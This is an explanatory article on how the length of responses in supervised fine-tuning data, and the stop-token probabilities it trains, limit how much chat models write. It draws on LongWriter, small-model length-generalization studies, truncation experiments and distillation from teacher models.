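# How the response lengths in supervised training data limit how much a language model will write

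## How a chat model decides when to stop writing

A large language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In 2024, models that could take in a whole novel would end a response after about 2,000 words, even when the user asked for 10,000. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traced this limit to the stage of training in which a model learns to reproduce example responses, nearly all of them short. Other experiments support that explanation, qualify it or find ways around the limit. They also bear on how far this late and comparatively small stage of training determines what a model does, as distinct from what the much larger stage before it made the model able to do.

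### Tokens, pretraining and fine-tuning

Models process text as tokens, which average about three quarters of a word in English. Given all the tokens so far, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software that runs the model picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The user's message, or prompt, is the fixed opening of the text, and the response is whatever the model adds to it.

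Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Developers adjust the model's internal parameters to make the token that actually came next in web pages, books and code more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text well but has not been trained to answer anyone. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) gives examples of how base models respond to prompts. One prompt described the troubles of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for a creative solution. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B added another question about what Clara should do, as if it were completing an exercise sheet. When prompts ended with the mark that closes a block of code, base models often wrote nothing.

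Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns a base model into a chat model. Developers collect instructions, pair each one with a good response, and train the model to reproduce the response. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this training as minimizing the average of −log p(response | instruction) over the examples, where p is the probability that the model gives to the entire response. The dataset can be small, such as the 1,030 examples used in that paper. Each example has a fixed format: a marker that opens the user's turn, the instruction, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a token that marks the end.

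A chat model ends its response by producing an end-of-sequence token, or stop token, which tells the software to stop generating. At every position, the model divides probability among all the tokens in its vocabulary, including the stop token. It has no timer or separate length setting. Dräger (2026) points out in *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* that the stop token enters the training loss like any other token.

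A model's ability to write the right content is separate from its ability to stop, a distinction that Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) drew in their work on small models, *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) describe how a model at the Chinese company Baidu underwent continued pretraining with training code that mistakenly left the stop token out of the loss. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell by nearly half, to 25.14. Its reasoning was intact, and it often gave the correct answer but then kept writing. When the researchers put the stop token back into the loss, with the training data unchanged, the score rose to 66.44, higher than before the mistake. *Not All Tokens Matter Equally* (2026), a study of models that write medical reports,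 found that training on the stop token produced a distinct peak in its probability around the place where the reference report ended. Without that training, the probability stayed low there.

### Three limits on length

Discussions of how much a model can write often run together three different quantities.

The context window is the most tokens a model can handle at once, including both prompt and response. It depends on the network's design and the length of the texts used in training. The output cap is the most tokens that a provider or user lets the model write in one response. This software setting cuts the text off at the limit, even in the middle of a sentence. The effective output length is the greatest length a model reaches before it stops by itself, even when the user requests more.

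Context windows were already much larger than output caps in 2024. Bai and colleagues list Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a context window of 200,000 tokens and an output cap of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). OpenAI's GPT-4o mini had a context window of 128,000 tokens and an output cap of 16,384 tokens (roughly 12,000 words).

The cap can hide the effective output length. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a paper on models that must reason within a token budget, explains that if a model would stop by itself after T tokens and the cap is C, the recorded length is the smaller of T and C. A response of exactly C tokens therefore shows only that the model had not yet finished. Bai and colleagues set the caps as high as the providers allowed and checked that no response had reached them, so the 2,000 words they measured were where the models stopped by themselves. Raising the cap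 would not make such responses longer.

### The probability of stopping at each token

Let h_t be the probability that the model produces the stop token at position t, given that it has not done so earlier. For a response to have length n, counting the stop token, the model must pass up every earlier chance to stop and then take the one at n:

P(length = n) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_(n−1)) × h_n

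The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2023) derive this from the definition of a language model. They also prove that a response is certain to end if h_t equals 1 at some position, or if the values of h_t add up to infinity. If the values shrink too quickly, some responses never end. For example, with h_t = 1/(t+1)², half of all responses would go on forever unless the output cap stopped them.

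If a model has the same 1 in 500 chance of stopping at every token, its mean response length is 500 tokens, and half of its responses end by token 347. The chance of a response passing 4,000 tokens is (499/500)^4000, which is about 0.03%, or one response in 3,000. The model is 99.8% likely to continue at each step, but multiplying that probability over thousands of steps makes long responses rare. For half of the responses to pass 4,000 tokens, the chance of stopping at each token would have to fall to about 1 in 5,800.

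Fine-tuning sets these probabilities through the examples. Take the training responses to prompts of some one kind. Suppose that m of them are long enough to reach position t and that k of those end there. The part of the loss that concerns stopping at t is

−k log h_t − (m − k) log(1 − h_t)

and it is smallest when h_t = k/m. (The remainder of the loss concerns which word comes next if the text continues.) Training thus pushes the stop probability towards the share of responses that end at t among those that get that far.

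In real training data, this share becomes large quite early. Bai and colleagues describe 180,000 chat responses from the fine-tuning data of GLM-4, a Zhipu AI model. Of these, 72% had no more than 500 words, 98% no more than 1,000 and 99.9% no more than 2,000. So about 93% of the responses that passed 500 words ended by 1,000, and about 95% of those that passed 1,000 ended by 2,000. Only about 180 responses exceeded 2,000 words. If 95% of the remaining responses ended within each further thousand words, only about 4 in 100 billion of those that reached 2,000 words would reach 10,000.

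That last step is an extrapolation that the data cannot support. Past the longest example, m is zero, so the loss contains no term for h_t and nothing in training pushes the stop probability up or down. The ratio k/m reaches 1 where the longest example ends, but that length is not necessarily an absolute barrier, because a neural network does not store a separate number for each position. It computes the stop probability from the text with the same parameters everywhere, so its behavior at lengths absent from fine-tuning depends on how it generalizes. If it has learned to predict the end from length itself, it will stop. If it relies on signs that the text is complete, such as a concluding paragraph, it may continue for as long as those signs are missing. The formula cannot predict which of these happens, so experiments are needed to find out.

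### What the stop probability depends on

Treating the stop probability as constant also ignores differences between prompts. A trained model writes less for "What is the capital of Peru?" than for "Write a short story", so an average over prompts can mislead. Suppose the stop probability at every token is 1 in 100 for half of all prompts and 1 in 1,000 for the other half. The average is about 1 in 180 at the first token, but about 1 in 900 among responses still running after 500 tokens, because nearly all the responses with the higher stop probability have ended. The average falls fivefold even though the stop probability for each prompt never changes.

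Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how well a chat model's internal state predicts the length of its response. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict the length at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any of the response. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics problems, the probe's predictions were off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. Part of the remaining error is chance, because the prompt does not completely determine the length. Ten responses to the same prompt typically differed from their own median by about 30 tokens.

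The text written so far matters as well. In 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, a probe that read the internal state at every position clearly beat a countdown from the first estimate, so the state gains information about the remaining length as the response proceeds. When a small Qwen3 model wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to correct itself, the probe's estimate rose by 73 tokens on average, though the probe may merely have learned to react to that word. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on length instructions, reports that the state at the end of a response reflects the total length written, from the second layer onwards.

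It is harder to establish whether a model uses this information to decide when to stop. Merzouk and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations of one layer while Llama-3.1-8B was writing. The mean length was 227 tokens without the change and between 155 and 283 with it, depending on its sign and strength. However, they did not compare the effect with that of a random direction. All their data also come from responses that ended within 1,024 tokens, so the result shows little about texts of several thousand words. The causal evidence is firmer for much simpler networks. Dräger trained small recurrent networks, which carry a single internal state forward from step to step, to copy a sequence two, three or four times and then stop. The state encoded the number of steps left. When Dräger altered it to match a state with one fewer copy to go, the network stopped one copy early and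 got the whole output right in 94.4% of new cases. Chat models are far larger and have a different design, so this result only indicates how stopping can work.

A request for 10,000 words can in principle lower the stop probability throughout the response, because the model computes h_t from text that includes the request. Fine-tuning on responses of 100, 300 and 800 words to requests for those lengths could teach a model to use the requested number. But what it learns might not carry over to 10,000, which is more than ten times as large as any number in that data.

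### Stopping before fine-tuning

Pretraining data also contain a token that marks the end of each document, such as a web page or a book, but the document's length was not set by a user's request. Documents can be very long. A book of 100,000 tokens gives the model 99,999 examples of continuing and one of stopping.

Base models learn something about endings during pretraining. In *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked at the places where a small Qwen3 base model finished its answers to mathematics problems. The model initially gave its end-of-document token a probability of roughly 0.8 there. It gave a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ to the end-of-turn token, which the Qwen3 chat models prefer and which closes a turn in a conversation. SFT need not be the only stage that teaches a model to use the end-of-turn token. Yang and colleagues also studied K2-Horizon, whose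 developers released versions from several points in training, and found that most of the shift to this token had happened in an intermediate stage between pretraining and SFT.

A crude change may be enough to make a base model respond more like a chat model. Hewitt and colleagues took the base model Llama-2-7B and, without fine-tuning it, multiplied its token probabilities by factors from three hand-written rules. One rule steadily raised the stop token's score as the response grew longer, another penalized repetition, and the third adjusted the probabilities of 15 particular words. An automatic judge compared the results with those of a fine-tuned version of the same model. The base model won 2.4% of the comparisons on its own, 24.4% with all three rules, and 10.4% without the stopping rule. The adjusted model was still clearly worse than the fine-tuned one, but much of its improvement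 came from a growing tendency to end the response, which required no new knowledge.

Fine-tuning on short responses teaches a model by example to stop early. Bai and colleagues stress that the model has already seen far longer texts in pretraining than any chat response. It may never have learned to write at that length from a request alone, or it may have learned to but produce the stop token before the ability can show. A response that ends after 2,000 words is consistent with both explanations, so its length alone can't establish why a model trained on whole books stops after a few pages.

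## Small models trained on one range of lengths

Before chat models became common, researchers found that networks tend to write outputs similar in length to their training examples. They used models small enough to train from scratch many times, so they could vary the lengths in the training data while keeping nearly everything else the same.

### Editing strings and translating sentences

In *Sequence Length is a Domain*, Variš and Bojar (2021) trained small Transformers, the network design behind nearly all of today's chat models, to edit strings made of two characters, such as 0 and 1. The six tasks were copying a string, reversing it, and adding or removing a character at either end. They trained a model for each task on 28,000 strings of 11 to 15 characters. An output counted as correct only if every character matched.

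On new strings of 11 to 15 characters, copying was 100% correct. Accuracy fell to 62.6% on strings of up to 10 characters and to 0% on strings of 16 to 20. It was also 0% for the other five tasks on the longer strings. The model that removed the last character was 100% correct in its training range but only 0.1% correct on shorter strings. Training one model on all six tasks together hardly helped.

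Variš and Bojar concluded that the models had not learned the procedure, even for a task as simple as copying. The scores alone do not establish this, because they count only exact matches. A model that copied the first 15 characters of an 18-character string and then stopped would score zero, the same as a model that could not copy at all.

The same researchers then studied translation from English into Czech. They sorted a large collection of sentence pairs into bands by the length of the Czech sentence (1 to 10 tokens, 11 to 20, and so on up to 71 to 80) and trained a separate model on each band. They scored the results with BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. For every band of test sentences, the two best models were the one trained on that band and one trained on the whole collection.

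Output length accounted for most of the difference. Models trained on short sentences wrote short translations even when the input was long, and the reverse happened with models trained on long sentences. On test sentences of up to 10 tokens, the model trained on 71 to 80 tokens produced translations up to ten times too long.

The models dropped or repeated content to match the lengths they were trained on. One English sentence described a company that did not collect its mail and had closed its headquarters in Žižkov more than six years earlier. The model trained on 1 to 10 tokens wrote a fairly fluent Czech sentence that left out both the place and the date. The model trained on 51 to 60 tokens translated the whole sentence twice, in slightly different words the second time. The shortest band had 30.9 million training pairs and the longest had 0.4 million, which may explain some of the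 poor quality at the long end, but would not explain why the outputs were the length of the training examples.

### Joining short examples into long ones

If a model picks up length from its examples, joining short examples into long ones might be enough to raise the limit. Kondo, Hotate and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence Concatenation Approach to Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation*, had already improved the translation of long sentences by joining pairs of sentences and adding them to the usual training data. Variš and Bojar trained models on joined sentences alone. They built examples of 51 to 60 tokens from sentences in the three shortest bands, using an average of six, three or two sentences per example, depending on the band.

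Models trained on examples made by joining two or three sentences translated real sentences of 51 to 60 tokens about as well as a model trained on real sentences of that length. The model whose examples each joined six very short sentences fell behind once the test sentences passed 40 tokens. Variš and Bojar suggest that it never learned to connect words more than about 10 tokens apart, because nothing in its training data required this. In one of its translations, a word had the wrong grammatical form for its place in a long sentence. Joined examples could therefore teach the model to keep writing without teaching it how the parts of a long sentence depend on one another.

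Another of their experiments is closer to the way developers make a chat model. They took the model trained on the whole collection and fine-tuned it on one length band at a time, this time sorting by the length of the English sentence. Each fine-tuned model got worse at other lengths, despite the earlier training on all lengths, and it lost more on sentences longer than its band than on shorter ones. The fine-tuned models did not improve at their own lengths either. Translating every test sentence with the model fine-tuned for its band gave an overall BLEU score of 17.1, compared with 19.1 for the original model. A fall in BLEU, like a zero in the copying test, could come either from lost ability or from stopping too early.

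### Separating content from stopping

A year earlier, Newman and colleagues had designed a comparison to distinguish these two failures. They trained two versions of each network, one with a stop token at the end of every example and one without. At test time they used what they called a length oracle. They set the probability of the stop token to zero, let the network write past the end of any correct answer, and then cut the output at the point that gave the best score.

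This gives three scores. The first is the ordinary score, which requires a network to write the right content and end in the right place. The second uses the oracle, so a network trained on stop tokens only has to get the content right. The third also uses the oracle, but with a network trained without stop tokens. If the third score is higher than the second, learning when to stop has made the content worse.

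Their simplest task used strings of correctly nested brackets of two kinds. To close the right bracket, a network has to keep track of which ones are open. The researchers trained small LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on strings with up to 4, 6 or 8 brackets open at once, and tested them on strings ten times as long. At the smallest depth, the training strings had 88 to 116 symbols and the test strings had about 1,000. Wherever a bracket could close, they checked whether the network gave the correct kind more than 80% of the probability it assigned to closing brackets.

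All the networks scored perfectly at the training lengths. At ten times those lengths, the networks trained with stop tokens scored 0.60 to 0.68, and those trained without them scored 0.86 to 0.98. This measure ignores where a network would end the string, so learning to predict the end had made the networks worse at remembering brackets. Even without stop tokens, the data indicated where a string could end, because every training string finished with all its brackets closed. When the researchers removed a random number of symbols from the end of each training string, the scores rose to 1.0 at all three depths.

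The second task, SCAN, is an artificial language of commands for a robot. The command "walk left twice" becomes four actions: turn left, walk, turn left, walk. Newman and colleagues trained networks on outputs up to a chosen length and tested them on longer ones, up to 48 actions. The table shows the share of test commands for which the entire output was correct.

| Network | Longest training output | Trained with stop tokens, ends by itself | Trained with stop tokens, oracle picks the end | Trained without stop tokens, oracle picks the end |
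|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| LSTM | 26 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| LSTM | 40 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 22 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Transformer | 26 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Transformer | 40 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Letting the oracle choose where the output ended made almost no difference for the LSTM trained on up to 22 actions. Once that model passed the longest training output, it tended to repeat its last action or produce irrelevant ones. The Transformers mostly failed to stop in the right place. The one trained on up to 40 actions got none of the longer commands right by itself, but 97% of them when the oracle chose the end. Researchers have since blocked the stop token in chat models as well.

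With the cutoff at 22 actions, most of the test commands were unfamiliar in content as well as length. About 80% contained a pattern such as "walk around left thrice", which takes 24 actions and so never appeared in training. The higher cutoffs therefore isolate the effect of length better.

The effect was much weaker in real language. Newman and colleagues trained German-English translation models on sentences of up to 10, 15 or 25 tokens and tested them on longer ones. The oracle raised BLEU by 2.9 to 5.2 points on the longer sentences, compared with 0.5 to 1.2 points at lengths seen in training. With the oracle in use, training without stop tokens changed the score by between −0.2 and +1.3 points, with no consistent pattern. The researchers had removed final punctuation from the training sentences, but they suspect that subtler signs of an approaching ending remained.

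Much of the loss also remained with the length corrected. With the oracle, the Transformers trained on up to 10 tokens still scored below 5 on longer sentences, compared with about 26 on sentences of lengths seen in training. But they learned from only about 61,000 sentence pairs, a tiny fraction of what Variš and Bojar used for their shortest band, so they may simply have been poor translators.

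### Length manifolds and length attractors

To see why stop tokens affected the content, Newman and colleagues plotted the LSTMs' internal states along the two directions in which the states varied most.

In the bracket task, the network's states formed clusters that corresponded to which brackets were open, and opening or closing a bracket moved the network from one cluster to another. In networks trained with stop tokens, the clusters were stretched, and the state moved from one end of a cluster towards the other as the string went on. The researchers called these stretched clusters length manifolds. The state thus reflected position in the string, which is irrelevant to which bracket should close next. In strings longer than any in training, the states gathered at the tips of the clusters or left them altogether, and the network began to close the wrong brackets. The clusters were much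 less stretched in networks trained without stop tokens.

A length attractor is a cluster that the network's state enters and does not leave. On SCAN, the state moved between clusters for different actions until the stop token became the most probable next token, and then it stayed in one cluster. Blocking the stop token at this point makes the network keep writing, but its state no longer changes as it must to work through the rest of the command, which would explain the repeated actions. Networks trained without stop tokens had no length attractor.

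These explanations rest on two-dimensional pictures, which captured 62% to 68% of the variation in the bracket networks and less than 30% in the SCAN networks. The researchers offer the link between stretched clusters and wrong brackets as a hypothesis.

A network trained without stop tokens can't be used by itself, since its output never ends. Newman and colleagues found a possible remedy for the bracket task. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal state could identify where a string was allowed to end, with 92% to 100% accuracy at ten times the training length. They found no equally simple solution for the other tasks. They suggest that stopping might generalize better if it depended on which parts of the input the output had already covered, instead of on position. The small network that Dräger studied was organized somewhat more like this, since its state reflected the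 number of steps left, regardless of how many copies the instruction had requested.

### Position encoding and pretraining

Part of the trouble with these early Transformers came from their absolute position embeddings, which mark each token as first, second, third and so on. A model can learn to associate the stop token with particular positions. Relative embeddings represent the distance between tokens instead. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, repeated the SCAN test with both kinds, with stop tokens and no oracle. With absolute embeddings, accuracy never exceeded 0.36. With relative embeddings, it was between 0.94 and 1.00 when the training cutoff was 27 actions or more, but only 0.20 at the 22-action cutoff, where the missing command pattern remained a problem.

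Copying improved in a similar way in *Repeat After Me* (2024), where a Transformer with a suitable position encoding, trained on strings of up to 50 tokens, copied strings of up to 1,000 tokens almost perfectly. The zero scores that Variš and Bojar recorded are therefore not inherent in the Transformer design.

The larger difference from chat models is pretraining. The networks in both early studies started from random parameters, and most were trained on only one task at one range of lengths, so they had no broader training on long text. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether pretraining matters. They took versions of a small language model saved at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on short examples of two tasks, adding numbers written in reverse and finding the shortest path through a maze. Versions with more pretraining did better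 on problems longer than those in the fine-tuning data.

Cai and colleagues found a similar benefit from training on a related task in small models trained from scratch. A model trained to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones, but it often succeeded at up to about 32 digits if it was also trained on subtraction at that length. Training on an unrelated task at the same length did not help. Pretraining on long documents might similarly help a chat model write longer responses, but the transfer worked best when the two tasks' training lengths differed by no more than a factor of two, and a request for 10,000 words is five times the usual 2,000-word limit. However, *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that pretraining made some kinds of copying and retrieval easier without removing the architecture's limits on generalizing to greater lengths. Fine-tuning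 directly on the missing skill could restore it.

Large pretrained models can still stop too early after fine-tuning on only short texts. In *AFRIDOC-MT*, Alabi, Azime and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models to translate between English and five African languages. One of them, LLaMAX3, was fine-tuned on single sentences and scored 64.1 out of 100 on health texts when it translated them one sentence at a time, but 30.0 when given ten sentences at a time. The same model fine-tuned on ten-sentence passages scored 62.6 on such passages. The sentence-trained version often wrote less than 70% of the expected length, but it also repeated words and phrases, so stopping early only partly explains its low score.

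Translation also differs from open-ended writing because the source text largely determines the length of the output. Bai and colleagues ran a more direct test for chat models by removing the longest responses from the fine-tuning data of GLM-4-9B.

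## Removing the longest responses from the training data

Before changing any training data, Bai and colleagues measured how much the chat models of 2024 would write on request. Their test, LongWrite-Ruler, has four writing tasks, each in English and Chinese: a novel about a teenage heroine who changes the world, an article on the history of the Roman Empire, a paper on climate change and the global economy, and a travel guide to China. They used each of the eight prompts to request 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 words, or characters in Chinese, for a total of 48 requests.

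### Eight models that stop near 2,000 words

They tested four commercial models and four open ones and averaged the response lengths over the eight prompts. The averages levelled off at around 2,000 words or below, whatever length they requested. When they requested more than 10,000 words, the averages fell because the models increasingly refused the task.

No response had reached its output cap. The researchers also checked for repeated text, which would have made the limit look too high, and found almost none.

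The models differed on a second test by the same researchers, which has 120 prompts adapted from real user requests, each with a stated length. The table gives the mean response length, again in words for English and characters for Chinese.

| Model | Output cap (tokens) | Requests for 500 to 2,000 words (mean 894) | Requests for 2,000 to 4,000 words (mean 2,477) | Requests for over 4,000 words (mean 8,000) |
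|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4,096 | 927 | 1,891 | 2,399 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 4,096 | 660 | 778 | 907 |
| GPT-4o | 4,096 | 885 | 1,515 | 1,549 |
| GPT-4o mini | 16,384 | 884 | 2,218 | 1,631 |
| GLM-4-9B-chat | 32,768 | 758 | 1,154 | 1,156 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32,768 | 819 | 1,277 | 959 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 32,768 | 709 | 880 | 1,427 |
| Mistral Large | 32,768 | 850 | 1,626 | 1,685 |

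The 2,000-word figure is closer to an upper bound for the group than to a length all the models share. For the longest requests, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about 900 words on average and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 2,400. Half of Claude's responses to those requests had at least 2,881 words, close to what a 4,096-token cap allows, so the cap may have limited the length of Claude's responses in this test. A cap cannot explain the results for GPT-4o mini, which could have written about 12,000 words but wrote 1,631, or for the open models, whose limit was twice as high. GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama model wrote less when asked for more than 4,000 words than when asked for 2,000 to 4,000.

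Other researchers found similar limits the following year. *WritingBench* (2025) reports that most models wrote no more than about 3,000 tokens, or 2,250 words. In *LIFEBench* (2025), most of the models that missed very long length targets stopped far below the maximum output length their providers advertised. In WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, Bai and colleagues found that users explicitly request over 2,000 words in more than 1% of prompts.

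### Three versions of one model

This test can't show why the eight models stop, because they have too much in common. All of them learned from example conversations, and their developers may also have preferred short answers because these are cheaper or easier to read. To isolate the effect of the examples, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned the base model GLM-4-9B three times on the 180,000 chat responses described earlier, each time after removing every response above a certain length. They then ran the LongWrite-Ruler prompts, requesting 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 words.

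| Longest response kept (words) | Examples kept | Greatest length the model reached (words) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 72%, about 129,600 | about 600 |
| 1,000 | 98%, about 176,400 | about 900 |
| 2,000 | 99.9%, about 179,800 | about 1,800 |

The versions trained on longer responses also wrote more on average at each requested length. All three started from the same base model, with the same pretraining and 128,000-token context window, so neither pretraining nor the context window can explain why one version stopped at 600 words and another at 1,800.

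The last two training sets differ by only about 3,400 examples out of 180,000, yet the limit doubled. Those examples have between 1,000 and 2,000 words each, so they raised the average response length by no more than about 40 words. A model that learned only the average length of its examples would hardly have changed. Going from the first set to the second added about 46,800 examples but raised the limit by only 300 words.

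The stop probabilities explain why so few examples can have such a large effect. In the set capped at 1,000 words, every response that reaches 900 words ends within the next 100. Across the three sets, only the 3,400 longer responses train the model to continue past 1,000 words. They are a tiny share of all the examples, but probably a large share of those whose prompts call for a long text, and the model can distinguish such prompts from the rest.

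Bai and colleagues conclude that the longest response in the fine-tuning data effectively caps what the model will write, but another of their results suggests that the number of long responses also matters. They trained GLM-4-9B on all 180,000 examples, about 180 of which exceed 2,000 words, and ran the test with 120 user prompts. On requests for more than 4,000 words, the model's length score was 0 out of 100. Under their scoring rule, this means that every response was at most a third of the requested length, or 2,000 words for a request of 6,000. About 180 long examples were too few to bring the model near the requested lengths, although about 3,400 had been enough to double the limit.

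The hypothesis can therefore mean either that the longest training example limits output length or that the rarity of long examples does. *Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs* (2024), a follow-up study, states both versions without distinguishing them. Taken literally, the first version is false. The full dataset contained responses above 2,000 words, but the model trained on it did not write responses that long. In a further experiment, the score stayed at 0 even with 6,000 long texts in the training data, when a model had written the instructions for those texts after the fact.

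### How much three training runs can establish

A straight line fits the experiment's three data points well, with the model's output limit rising by about 0.8 words for each word added to the cap on training responses. However, Bai and colleagues report only one training run per point, so it is unclear how much the limit would vary by chance between runs. They tested no cap above 2,000 words, so extending the line to 10,000 would be a guess. They examined that range instead by adding long responses to the data.

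All three points also come from one model with 9 billion parameters, and other base models can react differently to the same fine-tuning data. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 mostly short responses generated by an OpenAI model. It then tried to get longer replies by changing the prompt. Asking for a certain number of paragraphs worked with Mistral, but none of the prompts worked with Llama-2. The short examples may have made long replies unlikely in both models, but a request could overcome this only in Mistral.

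The result may not apply to the commercial models in the test. OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the fine-tuning data for these models, and they also trained them on human preferences, which can change response length. The GLM-4-9B experiment shows that a shortage of long examples is enough to produce a low limit, but not that it is the only possible cause or that adding long examples is the only way to raise the limit. *LongWriter-Zero* reports very long outputs from reinforcement learning without synthetic long examples.

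A more serious problem is that removing a long response also removes the prompt that called for it. Suppose a user asked for a 2,000-word essay and the response had 1,900 words. The 1,000-word filter deletes the pair, so the model loses an example of writing past 1,000 words and of roughly matching the length a user requested.

The filter can also leave misleading examples in the data. It removes responses that meet a request for 2,000 words but keeps a 900-word response to the same request, which teaches the model to disregard large numbers in prompts. Bai and colleagues do not say how many of the 180,000 prompts state a length, so the size of this effect is unknown. An experiment that kept every prompt and replaced the long responses with shorter ones would create more of these mismatches, but comparing its results with those of the original filter would show how much the mismatches contribute.

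The version trained on responses of up to 500 words reached an average of about 600 words over eight prompts. Bai and colleagues summarize their hypothesis as "one can only speak as long as one has read", but this model wrote about a fifth more than the longest response in its fine-tuning data. Some overshoot is possible because the training loss does not constrain when the model stops after it passes the length of the longest example. Still, 600 words is far below the 4,000 requested in the longest prompts.

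### Cutting responses off instead of removing them

Bai and colleagues removed long responses, so every remaining response was short and complete. Cutting off the ends of long examples instead gives a very different result. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 difficult problems, mostly in mathematics and science, with the reasoning written out. They trained one version on examples cut off at 4,096 tokens, so the longer ones lost their endings, and another on the complete examples.

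Shortening the fine-tuning examples increased the model's average response on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition from 6,984 tokens to 20,721, about five times the length of the longest shortened example.

The formula for the stop probability predicts this direction. An example cut off at 4,096 tokens adds to the number of responses that reach each position but not to the number that end there. If Bai and colleagues had cut their long responses off at 1,000 words, with no stop token at the cut, the limit might have gone up instead of down. The low limits in their experiment probably came more from the many early endings than from the lack of long text.

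The comparison is limited because the Qwen model was already a chat model and had learned to stop before this training began. Reasoning about a hard problem also has no natural length, and a model that fails to find the answer can keep trying. A 20,000-token essay has to keep developing its subject, and this experiment doesn't test whether a model can do that.

Training on long examples can increase the share of overlong responses, even when the examples end exactly where desired. Nous Research wanted its Hermes 4 family of open models to finish their reasoning within 20,000 tokens. According to the *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025), the developers made examples of long reasoning that ended at this limit and mixed them with some of the earlier fine-tuning data. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of overlong responses rose from 18.2% to 49.6%.

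The developers attribute this to phrases such as "Alternatively", which open a new line of thought and are common in long reasoning. Each example had about 20,000 tokens that taught the model to write in this style and only one that taught it to stop. They then tried computing the loss on the stop tokens alone, so that the model would learn when to stop without learning to imitate the rest. Their result suggests that both the style of fine-tuning examples and the position of their last token influence length.

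### Copying responses from other chat models

Models from different companies stopped at broadly similar lengths, although one might expect their limits to differ if short responses in the training data cause them. Bai and colleagues point out that many fine-tuning datasets consist of responses written by an existing chat model. A developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a new model, the student, on the answers. If the teacher never writes more than 2,000 words, the dataset contains no responses above that length, and the student learns to stop there too. The student may later serve as the teacher for another model.

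Copying a teacher model's responses also creates the kind of mismatch that the filter left behind, where a request for a long text is paired with a short answer. For example, the teacher may write 1,500 words when the prompt asks for 10,000. The student may also learn to refuse long requests, since the teachers in the LongWrite-Ruler test refused more often as the requested length grew.

Bai and colleagues did not test this explanation by training students on answers from different teachers. Later researchers trained such students for other purposes, and some of their data are cleaner than those of the filtering experiment. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), the AllSpark Team fine-tuned copies of one student model on the same set of about 9,600 questions about long documents, changing only the teacher that answered them. Any difference between the students therefore cannot come from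 missing prompts.

On a separate set of test questions, each student's reasoning had about the same median length as its teacher's. The median was 2,821 tokens for GLM-5.2 and 2,936 for its student, 3,764 for Kimi-K3 and 4,109 for its student, and 7,850 for Qwen3.8-2.4T and 7,626 for its student. The student model's median before this training was 3,026 tokens, so training on Qwen3.8-2.4T's examples made its reasoning about two and a half times as long. The students' final answers were also close in length to their teachers', though answer length varied less from one teacher to another than reasoning length did.

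The students copied their teachers' skill less faithfully. Kimi-K3 was the best of the three teachers, with 27.0% of the test tasks correct, but its student got only 19.7%, the lowest score of the three students. The AllSpark Team suggest that this student learned to reason as briefly as Kimi-K3 but could not accomplish as much in that length.

The gap was even larger when the examples showed only a teacher's conclusions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning*, fine-tuned four small Qwen3 models on solutions to 2,400 mathematics problems from each of three teachers. One teacher was GPT-5.6 Luna, whose provider returns the final answer but hides the reasoning. Luna's answers averaged 247 tokens, compared with about 4,000 for the other two teachers, whose reasoning was visible. All four Qwen3 models gradually wrote shorter responses as they trained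 on Luna's answers. The smallest model's score on competition problems fell from 10.8% to 2.8%, although Luna scored 87.2%.

Average length is only part of the explanation. The other two teachers wrote solutions of about equal length, but one teacher's students kept roughly their original response length, while the other's usually wrote more. Chen and colleagues do not identify the reason. It may be a difference in style, as with the long reasoning in the Hermes 4 data.

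Two other studies report the same kind of imitation. *π²* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter student model's response lengths were distributed very similarly to its teacher's. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on one set of long reasoning examples closely matched their length and tone.

These comparisons are strong evidence about how much a student typically writes, but less direct evidence about the most it can write. None of them asked a student for a text several times longer than anything its teacher had written, so a student that normally matches its teacher's length might still write far more on request. The filtering experiment makes that unlikely for GLM-4-9B, because all three versions of the model wrote well under 4,000 words when asked for that many.

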